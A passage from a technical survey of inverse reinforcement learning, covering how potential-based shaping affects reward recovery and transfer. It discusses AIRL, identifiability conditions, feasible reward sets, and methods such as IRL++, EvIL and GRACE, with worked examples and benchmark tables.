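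−0.073 + 0.9 × (−0.154) + 0.81 × (−0.171) + 0.729 × (−0.19) ≈ −0.488

Pressing right forever earns 0, so the agent presses right, bumps into the wall at square 0 and never reaches the goal. More training only reinforces this choice.

The 1999 theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including those of the swapped corridor, so the shaping itself did not cause the failure. If IRL had stored the same shaping by transition, as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′, the swap would do no harm. A move to the right would still earn 0, whichever button caused it. Pressing right forever on square 0 would earn −0.073 on every step, or −0.729 in total, so the agent would learn to press left.

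| Reward | Depends on | Moves the agent must look ahead | Best policy after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for entering square 4 | the next square | 4 | reaches the goal |
| Expert's advantage | the square and the button | 1 | presses right forever |
| Goal reward shaped with V* | the square and the next square | 1 | reaches the goal |

The harm comes from turning a reward for transitions into a reward for actions. If T(s,a) is the square that button a used to lead to, the stored reward is

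R + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

and T is out of date after the swap. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states. The agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, and earns 1 when it returns from one and −1 when it returns from the other. A reward that pays for the choice of button instead of the return leads to the same behaviour, until a change in the dynamics makes each button lead to the other room.

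They also state a more general result, that a reward can be right for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. Their proof uses a reward that depends on the action. A shaping reward stored for each transition is an exception to this result, because it depends on the next state but still preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics.

Storing the shaping by transition preserves the optimal policy but doesn't guarantee that learning stays easy. The swap left every square as far from the goal as before, so V* was still the best potential. But in one of Fu and colleagues' tests, the agent has to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. The old potential would draw a new learner to the left, where the way is now blocked. Going right would still be optimal, but the learner could take longer to discover this than it would without shaping.

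### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' solution was to split f into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Since g depends only on the state, it cannot reward one button more than another in the same state. The function h represents the shaping. After training, g is the reward to use in new environments.

They proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant under three conditions. The true reward has to depend only on the state, moves have to be deterministic, and the states have to be linked in a way explained below. The proof also assumes that training reaches the best possible classifier, so that f is the advantage, which for deterministic moves is r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s). Setting the two expressions for f equal and collecting the terms in s on the left gives

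[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V*(s)] = γ[V*(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on the next state, so V* − h must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, V* − h is the same everywhere, so h = V* + c for some constant c, and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

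In the corridor, square 1 leads to squares 0 and 2, square 2 leads to 1 and 3, and square 3 leads to 2 and 4. These links leave the even and odd squares in separate groups. Square 0 connects the groups, because pressing left there leaves the agent on square 0 and pressing right takes it to square 1. The corridor meets the condition only because the agent stays in place when it hits the wall.

Now suppose six squares form a ring, and every press moves the agent to a neighbouring square. The true reward is 1 for each step spent on square 3. Adding 2 to the reward on every even square doesn't change the expert's behaviour, because the agent always alternates between even and odd squares, so every policy collects the extra reward at the same times from a given starting square. But if the recovered reward includes this extra 2, it can mislead the agent in a new version of the ring that has a button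 for waiting. Under the true reward, the agent should wait on square 3, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under the recovered reward, it would wait on an even square, which seems to be worth 20.

Even the leftover constant, which has no effect on the best behavior in a task that never ends, can change it in a task that does. In the corridor, an extra 0.2 per move would make wandering forever worth 2 and entering the goal from square 3 worth 1.2, so the agent would never finish.

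### How well the recovered rewards transferred

Fu and colleagues first tried random tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, where only actions taken in state 0 earned a reward. The version whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward, which led to optimal behaviour after the transition probabilities changed. The version whose reward could also depend on actions recovered a shaped advantage, which did little better than random moves in the new environment.

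They then trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to run forwards, and tested the result on an ant with two shrunken, disabled front legs. The table shows the average scores over five runs.

| Method | Score with disabled legs |
| --- | --- |
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Whole-trajectory classifier, reward with actions | −44.8 |
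| GAIL's policy, used without retraining | −58.8 |

The AIRL agent found a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% as high as an agent trained on the true reward. In the maze with the moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Fu and colleagues credit this transfer to the learned reward containing little shaping. Less shaping also gives a new learner less guidance. The robot and maze tests compare scores, so they don't measure how much longer learning takes without shaping.

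Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores even when the environment did not change. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not, while the expert scored 1,811. One possible reason is that a state-only reward cannot penalize effort. The drop was smaller on the ant with all its legs, from 1,239 to 1,089.

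### Objections to the conditions

Later researchers found the linking condition too weak or too hard to check. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a counterexample with only one action. If that action can lead from any state to any other, all the states are linked, but an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward. The links must therefore come from different actions.

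Random moves cause a related problem. The potential then affects behaviour only through its average over the next states, so it can differ between those states as long as every action gives the same average. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that either moves are deterministic or each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Under this assumption, they proved that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

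*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that meet Fu and colleagues' condition but in which AIRL fails to recover the reward. It proposes a different condition, that P − I should have rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states and |S| is the number of states. This is the highest possible rank because each row of P − I sums to zero. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) used random matrix theory to argue that the rank condition holds with high probability even if P cannot be observed. They conclude that the AIRL framework is sound and that poor transfer comes from the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside it.

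On the six-state ring, P − I has the required rank of 5 for an agent that goes left or right at random. Yet the extra reward on the even squares has no effect on behaviour, so a high rank is not enough if P describes a single policy. Training variance may explain some of the failures, but it cannot explain the failure to recover a reward that no amount of behaviour would reveal.

### What one environment leaves open

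Later theoretical work studied what an observer could learn from perfect knowledge of the expert's policy and the transition probabilities, which ruled out noise and poor training as causes of failure. For a maximum-entropy expert, each choice of value function gives exactly one reward that fits the policy, by the formula in the section on the 2000 paper. Cao and colleagues explain why by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n numbers stay free. In the corridor, the reward for squares 0 to 3 has eight numbers. The policy fixes four of them, and the other four are the values of the squares.

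Economists had reached a similar result in 2002, in a model with a different source of randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the result as a property of the model that no estimator can overcome. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to tasks with continuous states and actions, where the reward for anything the expert never does is also undetermined.

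An expert who never makes mistakes reveals even less about the reward. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined. In the corridor, a perfect expert shows only that moving left is worse than moving right, so any negative advantages for moving left would fit its behavior. An expert who sometimes errs also shows how much worse moving left is, because it makes worse mistakes less often. Its behavior determines the reward except for shaping and changes to the rewards for individual next states that leave each action's average reward the same.

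Those last changes matter a great deal for transfer. In the original corridor, pressing right on square 0 never leaves the agent on square 0, so a reward that depends on the square, the button and the next square could assign 100 to that event without affecting the expert's behaviour. After the swap, every right press on square 0 would earn that 100. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that for any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any function L of state and action, some reward fits the old data perfectly and yet has an average value of L(s,a) under the new dynamics for every action whose effects have changed. The old data therefore don't constrain the average reward for those actions at all.

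This result depends on letting the reward vary with the action and the next state together. If the reward in the corridor depends only on the square the agent leaves and the square it enters, swapping the buttons creates no new pairs of squares, but opening a door or adding a shortcut does.

Some kinds of data narrow down the reward function further than demonstrations do. Skalse and colleagues considered a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and makes more mistakes when the two returns are close. Given unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of how the mistakes arise, the person's choices determine the reward of every possible transition, including any shaping, because a stretch can be as short as one move. Comparisons of whole episodes that begin in the usual starting states don't determine all of these rewards.

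### Sets of feasible rewards

Since the data do not determine a single reward, an algorithm can instead return all the rewards that fit. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues introduced the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's inequalities already described this set for state rewards. Metelli and colleagues studied how much data an algorithm needs to estimate it.

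Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, proved that estimating the whole set is not feasible when there are very many states, even if the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. They replace the yes-or-no test of membership with a graded measure, compatibility, which depends on how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under a given reward. With this measure, the data needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states. Because the measure is a difference between two returns, it rates a sparse reward and its shaped versions equally, as the objectives of earlier IRL methods do.

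*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses feasible sets to learn from several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best. Each limit excludes some rewards, and the method keeps the rest. It was tested on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the recovered reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the combined behaviour of demonstrators who all ignored most of the portals.

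The remaining set still contains useless rewards, such as a constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the most. This excludes the constant reward but doesn't favour easy rewards. Extra demonstrators in the same environment can't remove the ambiguity that shaping causes.

### Two discount factors or two environments

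A different environment can remove it. Cao and colleagues consider two maximum-entropy agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Two rewards that both fit the first agent differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] for some function w. Two rewards that both fit the second agent differ by an expression of the same form, with another function w̃, its own discount γ̃ and its own transitions. A difference that neither agent reveals must therefore satisfy

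w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where Ẽ averages over the second agent's transitions. If this equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

Two discounts help because a less patient agent gives less weight to the future, so comparing its choices with the patient agent's shows how much of a preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. In a deterministic task, two discounts are enough if all the states are linked. They are not enough on the ring, because an agent there alternates between even and odd squares however patient it is.

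The second environment also has to differ from the first in the right way. On the ring, swapping the buttons gives no new information about the even squares, because every press still moves the agent from even to odd or back. If the right button makes the agent wait, the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the equation has only constant solutions, it can be close to having others, in which case small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

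A deadline can serve the same purpose within one environment. Kuno Kim and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time. An agent weighs the future differently with ten steps left than with two, so its choices at different times act like data from several tasks. Cao and colleagues extended this result to moves with random outcomes. Their result applies, for example, when the agent can stay put in its starting state and the deadline is longer than the number of moves needed to reach any other state. If the corridor's episodes always lasted a fixed number of steps, five steps would be enough, but no deadline would help on the ring.

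A reward can transfer without being fully identified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Rolland and colleagues (2022) with proving that two environments can be enough to guarantee this, assuming full knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the guarantee to rewards learned from a limited number of demonstrations. The learned reward transfers to any dynamics if there are at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, and to small local changes in the dynamics if there is only one expert.

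### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

The choice of environment therefore matters as much as the number of demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that have the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both. Demonstrations in the second grid are consistent with more rewards, and one learned there can fail in the first.

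In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the learner a list of possible dynamics, such as different frictions or object weights, and let it pick one for each new demonstration. The method measures how strongly the expert's behaviour under given dynamics would change if the reward changed in a given direction. A change that amounts to shaping under those dynamics has no effect on the behaviour. The learner first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then keeps choosing the dynamics that would add the most information to what it already has. Once the estimate is reliable, the worst loss in return on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list.

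For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that no environment on the list reveals. The table shows its effect in random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations (multiplied by 100; lower is better). They used two sets of ten training environments, one in which all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts and one in which the differences were uneven.

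| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner chooses from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Copying the expert, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With one training environment, IRL did worse than copying the expert's actions. The recovered reward transferred badly because it was too specific to the environment it was learned in. Choosing the environments helped most when some pairs differed much more than others. When all pairs differed by similar amounts, taking the environments in turn worked almost as well.

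In a second test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with random walls. It needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly across the mazes, and it often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the maximum-entropy expert wanders at random. This shows that the squares it can reach all have the same reward, which rules out shaping between them.

Villin and colleagues could calculate the best policy for each reward directly, because their tasks were small. Their results therefore don't measure how long a learner would take to retrain on the sparse rewards of the mazes.

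## From 2023: reshaping the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers

Training a new policy on a recovered reward can take millions of steps. From 2023, several groups tried to reduce that number by improving the recovered reward, either by adding a potential or by having a language model rewrite it. They also found that many recovered rewards cannot produce a good new policy, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

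### A potential halfway to the optimal value

Cooke and colleagues looked for the potential that minimizes the effective horizon, which measures how far ahead a learner must in effect plan. They presented the idea, which they called a proof of concept, in a 2024 Tiny Paper, a short format at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They assume that IRL has already found a reward R₀ that fits the expert. They also use trajectories from an agent that moves at random, which ordinary IRL doesn't have.

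The effective horizon itself is hard to calculate, so they worked with an upper bound that Laidlaw and colleagues had proved. With one step of look-ahead, the bound is

H ≤ 1 + max log_|A| [Q_rand(s,a) V*(s) / Δ(s)²] + C

The maximum is over states and actions. Q_rand(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and moving at random afterwards, Δ(s) is the gap between the best and second-best values of Q_rand(s,a) in s, and C does not depend on the reward. The fraction compares the noise in the returns with the gap between actions. If rewards are never negative and moves are deterministic, every return from s lies between 0 and V*(s), so the variance of the returns after taking a is at most Q_rand(s,a) × V*(s). A planner that compares actions by playing random episodes needs more episodes when this variance is large relative to the squared gap.

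Shaping with a potential Φ lowers both values by Φ(s) and leaves the gap alone. Cooke and colleagues therefore look for the Φ(s) that minimises

[Q_rand(s,a) − Φ(s)] × [V*(s) − Φ(s)]

Plotted against Φ(s), this product is a parabola that crosses zero at Q_rand and at V* and is lowest halfway between them. For the random policy's best action, that gives

Φ(s) = ½ [maxₐ Q_rand(s,a) + V*(s)]

But at this potential the two factors are equal in size and opposite in sign. Their product is −¼(V* − maxₐ Q_rand)², which is negative in most states and zero where random play after the best first move already earns V*. The logarithm is undefined in both cases, so the bound does not apply at the potential that is supposed to minimise it. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues requires non-negative rewards. Under that condition, V* is at least maxₐ Q_rand, which is at least the gap, so the fraction is never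 below 1. The midpoint potential violates the condition because it makes the expected return of random play negative, which can only happen if some shaped rewards are negative.

Even a smaller fraction would not have meant that the task was easier, because shaping with a potential that is zero at the end of an episode does not change the effective horizon. Where the theorem holds, shaping can only tighten the bound.

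The potential may still be a good one, and in the corridor it is. The table gives the values for γ = 0.9.

| Square | V* | Best Q_rand | Midpoint potential | Shaped reward, right | Shaped reward, left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0.040 | −0.052 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.425 | 0.617 | 0.076 | −0.153 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.641 | 0.771 | 0.129 | −0.215 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.307 |

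Every move to the right now has a higher reward than any move to the left, and the Q-learner that breaks ties by going left enters the goal on its eleventh move, as it did with V* as the potential. The bound is the same for the midpoint as for V*, though, because it depends on the worst state. On square 3 the product cannot go below zero, since the best first move already ends the episode, and with V* as the potential the product is zero on every square.

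The formula also contains V*, and Cooke and colleagues concede that an agent that knew V* could already solve the task by stepping to the best neighbouring state. They suggest that a future IRL algorithm might update its estimates of V* and Q_rand as it runs, and they note that Q_rand is much easier to estimate.

Their experiment used a 5 by 5 grid with deterministic moves. They fixed R₀, computed the optimal policy, estimated V* and Q_rand by simulation, and built the shaped reward from them. They also ran maximum-entropy IRL on the optimal policy to get a third reward. They then trained DQN on each reward with 500 random seeds, for 50,000 steps per seed, and scored every run with R₀. DQN reached the best return sooner with the shaped reward than with R₀. With the maximum-entropy reward, the agent settled in one state without reaching the goal.

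This result shows that a potential built from V* helps DQN on a small grid. The experiment included no other potentials, so it doesn't show that the midpoint is better than the alternatives. It also doesn't show that shaping can fix a reward from IRL, because Cooke and colleagues shaped R₀ but not the maximum-entropy reward, which had failed.

### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

A recovered reward may be correct but hard to learn from, or its optimal policy may differ from the expert's. Potential-based shaping can help only with the first problem, because it doesn't change the optimal policy.

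Older IRL methods offer some protection against a wrong reward. They train a policy to completion on each candidate, so the reward they return has already produced a good policy from scratch. GAIL and its successors save computation by improving the policy only a little after each change to the reward. Their learner follows a long sequence of rewards, and the last one only has to correct a nearly finished policy. In the corridor, once the learner goes right on squares 0 to 2 and errs only on square 3, a classifier can tell it from the expert by its behaviour on square 3 alone. The reward can then drift on the other squares, where a new learner starts.

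Sapora and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by taking the final reward from a GAIL-style method and training a new policy on it in the same environment. On the four-legged Ant, the new policy ended with a negative score. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it stopped improving well below the performance it should have reached.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, found the same failure with AIRL on a simulated robot arm. They split the reward into a known part for the task, such as closing a drawer, and an unknown part for how the arm should move, such as its speed. The learner trained alongside the reward picked up the right speed from 60,000 expert trajectories. A new agent trained on the finished reward did not, even with the same task and target. Every agent completed the main task, so testing only task success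 would have missed the problem.

They addressed this by training one shared reward on several tasks at once, so that it could not depend on behavior specific to one of them. The tasks had to vary widely. When they learned the reward from only one kind of task, new agents moved at 82% to 93% of the target speed in that kind of task and at 20% to 50% in four others.

The problem also arises when rewards are learned from comparisons. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) simulated a person who compares short stretches of behaviour, and trained new agents on the resulting rewards. On HalfCheetah, giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons raised its own score but lowered the new agents' scores. They suspect that a well-trained agent supplies almost only good behaviour to compare, so the learned reward fits that behaviour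 closely but gives little guidance to an untrained agent.

Their other task had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. They computed the best policy for each learned reward directly, so slow learning cannot explain the failures. The original agents had rarely visited the outer room, and the learned reward sometimes gave that room high values without support in the data. With a single reward network, almost as many new agents did much worse than the original as did much better. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

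A reward can also work for one length of training and fail for a longer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward with feedback and then trains new policies on it. These policies were nearly optimal in three simulated tasks, but in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance fell when training lasted much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps, which limits what a better learner could gain from the reward.

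### Three changes to the training of the reward

Sapora and colleagues therefore first changed IRL so that its reward could train a new policy, then added a potential to speed up training. The changed method, IRL++, differs from GAIL in three main ways.

IRL++ trains the classifier on all the trajectories the learner has produced, while GAIL usually uses only the latest ones. The reward therefore still penalises early mistakes that the learner has stopped making but a new learner will repeat. IRL++ also trains five classifiers, each with its own learner, and uses their average as the reward. Five learners cover more states than one, and averaging reduces the effect of a very high value that one classifier assigns to a state no learner has visited.

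The last change restarts the learner from scratch at random moments, with a probability that falls steadily during training. Each restart puts an untrained learner's behaviour back into the classifier's data. Early in training, the method therefore resembles the older algorithms that train a new policy for every reward, and later it resembles GAIL.

Sapora and colleagues removed or added these changes one at a time and measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in the states the learner visited.

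| Version | One learner | Five learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Plain IRL with trajectory buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Plain IRL with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| IRL++ without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The restarts made the largest difference, and with five learners they were almost enough on their own. A larger reward network did not help, so the plain method's problem was not a lack of capacity. The correlation is only an indirect measure, because two rewards with the same optimal policy can look quite different, as the goal reward and the step penalty do in the corridor. In the direct test, new policies trained on IRL++ rewards did far better than those trained on plain IRL rewards, although they needed a lot of training on Walker and Ant.

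### Evolving a potential

To speed up that training, Sapora and colleagues keep the recovered reward fixed and search for a potential, represented by a small neural network. They call the combination EvIL. The search uses an evolution strategy, a method that improves a solution by testing random variations of it. In each generation, it makes 64 copies of the network and adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters of copy i. For each copy, it then trains a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward plus that copy's shaping.

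The score of a copy is the area under its learning curve. The method measures the policy's return after every update and adds up the results, so a policy that improves early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. The parameters θ then move towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α/(64σ) × Σᵢ AUCᵢ εᵢ

Here AUCᵢ is the area for copy i, σ is the noise size and α is the step size. The update needs no formula for how the potential affects learning, which was the main difficulty for Hu and colleagues when they learned weights for a shaping reward. It also doesn't require estimating V* everywhere. The area under the curve depends heavily on what happens to beginners.

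Ordinary potential-based shaping would make the score easy to inflate. It lowers every return by Φ(s₁), the potential of the episode's first state, so the search could raise all the returns by making Φ(s₁) very low, without speeding up learning. EvIL prevents this by making the shaping rewards in each episode add up to exactly zero. Every move before the last earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the last earns Φ(s₁) − Φ(s_H), where s_H is the episode's last state.

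This form has no discount factor, so the cancellation is exact only for undiscounted returns. PPO, which trains the policies here, normally discounts returns, and this brings back the small incentive to stay in high-potential states. The search would avoid a potential that caused visible harm during the trial runs, because harm lowers the area under the curve, but it would not detect harm that appears only later in training.

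### Results on simulated robots

The search ran for 300 generations. On a 5 by 5 grid, it recovered V*. On simulated robots with their true, hand-written rewards, the evolved potential sped up learning compared with no shaping. It also matched or beat a strong alternative, using a fully trained expert's critic as the potential.

The main test used rewards that IRL++ recovered from 100 expert trajectories per robot. The evolved potential improved training on all four robots. On Hopper and Humanoid, the resulting policies matched or exceeded the expert, and on Ant they scored thousands of points above the policy trained on the plain IRL reward.

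The expert's critic did much worse here. It helped on Ant but slowed learning on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suggest that on those three robots a policy early in training visits states very different from the expert's, where the critic is unreliable. The critic may also have done worse because it had learned the expert's values under the true reward, while the new policy was training on a recovered reward with a different scale and different values. The critic performed well when the two rewards were the same, which fits this second explanation, but the experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

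They also tested whether the reward and its potential worked in environments that IRL had not used. In one test, the robot carried out a random action 5% of the time instead of the one its policy chose. In the other, they drew new limb lengths and joint ranges at random for Hopper, Walker and Ant, and tested ten variants of each. Hopper's leg length, for example, varied between 0.23 and 0.27, and its foot length between 0.1755 and 0.2145. In both tests, policies trained on the shaped reward beat policies trained on the unshaped IRL++ reward, and both beat a policy that copied the expert's actions. Copying suffered most when the limbs changed.

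These results are encouraging for rewards meant to be both easy to learn from and transferable. But the changes alter how the robot has to move, not where it has to go, so the old potential still points roughly the right way. A maze whose wall has moved to the other side, as in the AIRL experiments, would be a harder test.

### What the search costs

With 64 copies and 300 generations, the search trained 19,200 policies for each robot. For Hopper and Walker, each run covered the first 20% of normal training, so the total equals the training in about 3,840 full runs. For Ant and Humanoid, the runs were twice as long in the last 100 generations, which brings the total to about 5,120. (The paper's list of settings gives 600 generations, which would double all these figures.) If the potential halved the training needed for each new policy, the search for Hopper would save as much training as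 it used after 7,680 new policies.

Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that running the search on a real robot would take more interaction than it saves. They propose running it in a simulator instead. Developers of self-driving cars already run IRL in simulation, then optimise the recovered reward in the real world, where each step is slower and more dangerous. By the same reasoning, thousands of simulated runs are worthwhile if they reduce the number of real ones. This requires a reasonably accurate simulator, and the potential must still work despite differences between the simulator and reality, which the transfer tests only partly imitate. Where no simulator is available, they suggest learning a model of the environment and searching inside it, but they did not try this.

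### Starting from the expert's log-probabilities

A shaped reward is much easier to get from the expert's own policy. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of an action under that policy is the true reward shaped with V*, though this reward can fail when the environment changes. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a starting point for IRL rather than as the final reward.

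They wanted to explain a puzzle. Copying the expert gives a decent policy for almost nothing, so it ought to be a good start for a method like GAIL. In practice the policy quickly gets worse once adversarial training begins, and most of the advantage disappears. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert after K rounds. One of its terms is

(1/K) × {[J_r*(π_E) − J_r*(π₁)] − [J_r₁(π_E) − J_r₁(π₁)]}

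where J_r(π) is the return of policy π under reward r, r* is the true reward, and π₁ and r₁ are the policy and the reward at the start. Copying the expert shrinks another term in the bound, which measures how different π₁ is from π_E. It leaves this one alone, because r₁ is still random, and a random reward can train a good policy to become a bad one.

The term depends on r* only through a difference between two returns, which shaping does not change. A starting reward close to any shaped version of r* therefore makes the term small, even though nobody can recover r* itself from behaviour. Xu and colleagues fitted a policy to the expert's behaviour and used it as the starting policy, with its log-probabilities as the starting reward. Under assumptions they describe as mild, they proved a better bound than the standard method has, and their method outperformed existing ones in experiments.

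This works because the IRL objective doesn't distinguish between shaped versions of a reward, which is also why IRL can't select one that is easy to learn from. It shortens the IRL run. However, adversarial training keeps changing the reward after the start, and its objective still doesn't favor any shaped version, so the final reward isn't necessarily easier for a new learner to learn from.

### Rewards as code

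Researchers have also used language models for parts of the search. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses one to look for better formulas for turning a classifier's output into a reward. AIRL's formula for this step is log D − log(1 − D). In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) replace the classifier network with a Python program. Silvia Sapora led both this project and the work on EvIL.

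In Eureka, a language model writes rewards and a measure of success scores the policies that train on them. GRACE has no such measure and works from demonstrations. The model sees states from expert trajectories and from random ones, and writes a set of functions that each take a state and return a number. The method then repeatedly picks a function, preferring good ones, and shows the model its code with some of the states it scores badly. The model writes a revision, and the best 20 functions survive. The fitness of a reward r is the AIRL objective:

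f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], where D is the AIRL classifier with r(s) as its learned function

A reward scores well if it is high in expert states and low in the others. The method computes this score from stored states, without training a policy for every candidate reward. It occasionally trains a policy on the best reward and adds that policy's trajectories to the negative examples, which it did ten times on simulated robots. Finding a reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model and did not require evolution over thousands of training runs.

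The fitness function identifies what the expert achieves, but it does not favor rewards that are easy to learn from. In BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, episodes end on success, and Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues count only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. A function that returns 1 on success and 0 everywhere else therefore separates the examples perfectly, but this reward is sparse and gives an agent no signal until it succeeds.

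They therefore added a reshaping step for rewards that score well on the stored data but train poor policies. The language model receives whole expert trajectories, with the current reward at every state, and is told to rewrite the reward function so that the reward rises steadily along them. In a task that requires opening two doors, agents trained on the first reward got stuck, but after reshaping they learned faster and solved the task.

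### How well the code rewards train policies

The table shows average returns on the simulated robots over five runs. The GRACE column uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight language model; results with GPT-4o were similar.

| Robot | PPO on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
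| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did best among the imitation methods except on Humanoid, which has by far the longest state vector. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues think this is because the language model struggles to reason about long arrays. On Walker, the differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs, and GRACE's standard deviation was 600.

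The figures are success rates in BabyAI after ten million steps. Agents trained on rewards that GRACE derived from 8 demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000. The baseline in the first column trained on the true, sparse reward.

| Task | PPO on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Go to an object among distractors | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
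| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for all tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The first three rows come closest to what Ng and Russell asked for, because PPO learned much better from the reward that IRL recovered than from the true one. These rows are selected from 20 tasks, and in most of the others GRACE and the true reward were within a few points of each other. The recovered reward was much worse than the true one on the fourth task, which was one of three that the researchers invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. In the ball-sorting task, some of the generated rewards checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but ignored where it dropped them. A successful demonstration alone does not rule out such a reward, but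 a negative example with the balls in the wrong rooms would.

The third domain was the Clock app on an Android phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 for each of two stopwatch tasks. The rewards are computed from a text description of the screen. The timer reward gives 0.2 for having the timer tab open, up to 0.7 more for the share of digits entered correctly, and 100 when the time matches the request. The rewards separated the expert's screens perfectly from the negative examples, but this is weak evidence because the negative examples came from other apps, so a reward that only detected the Clock app would have separated most of them. Whether an agent can learn from the rewards is a better test, and Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues report that agents did so on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone.

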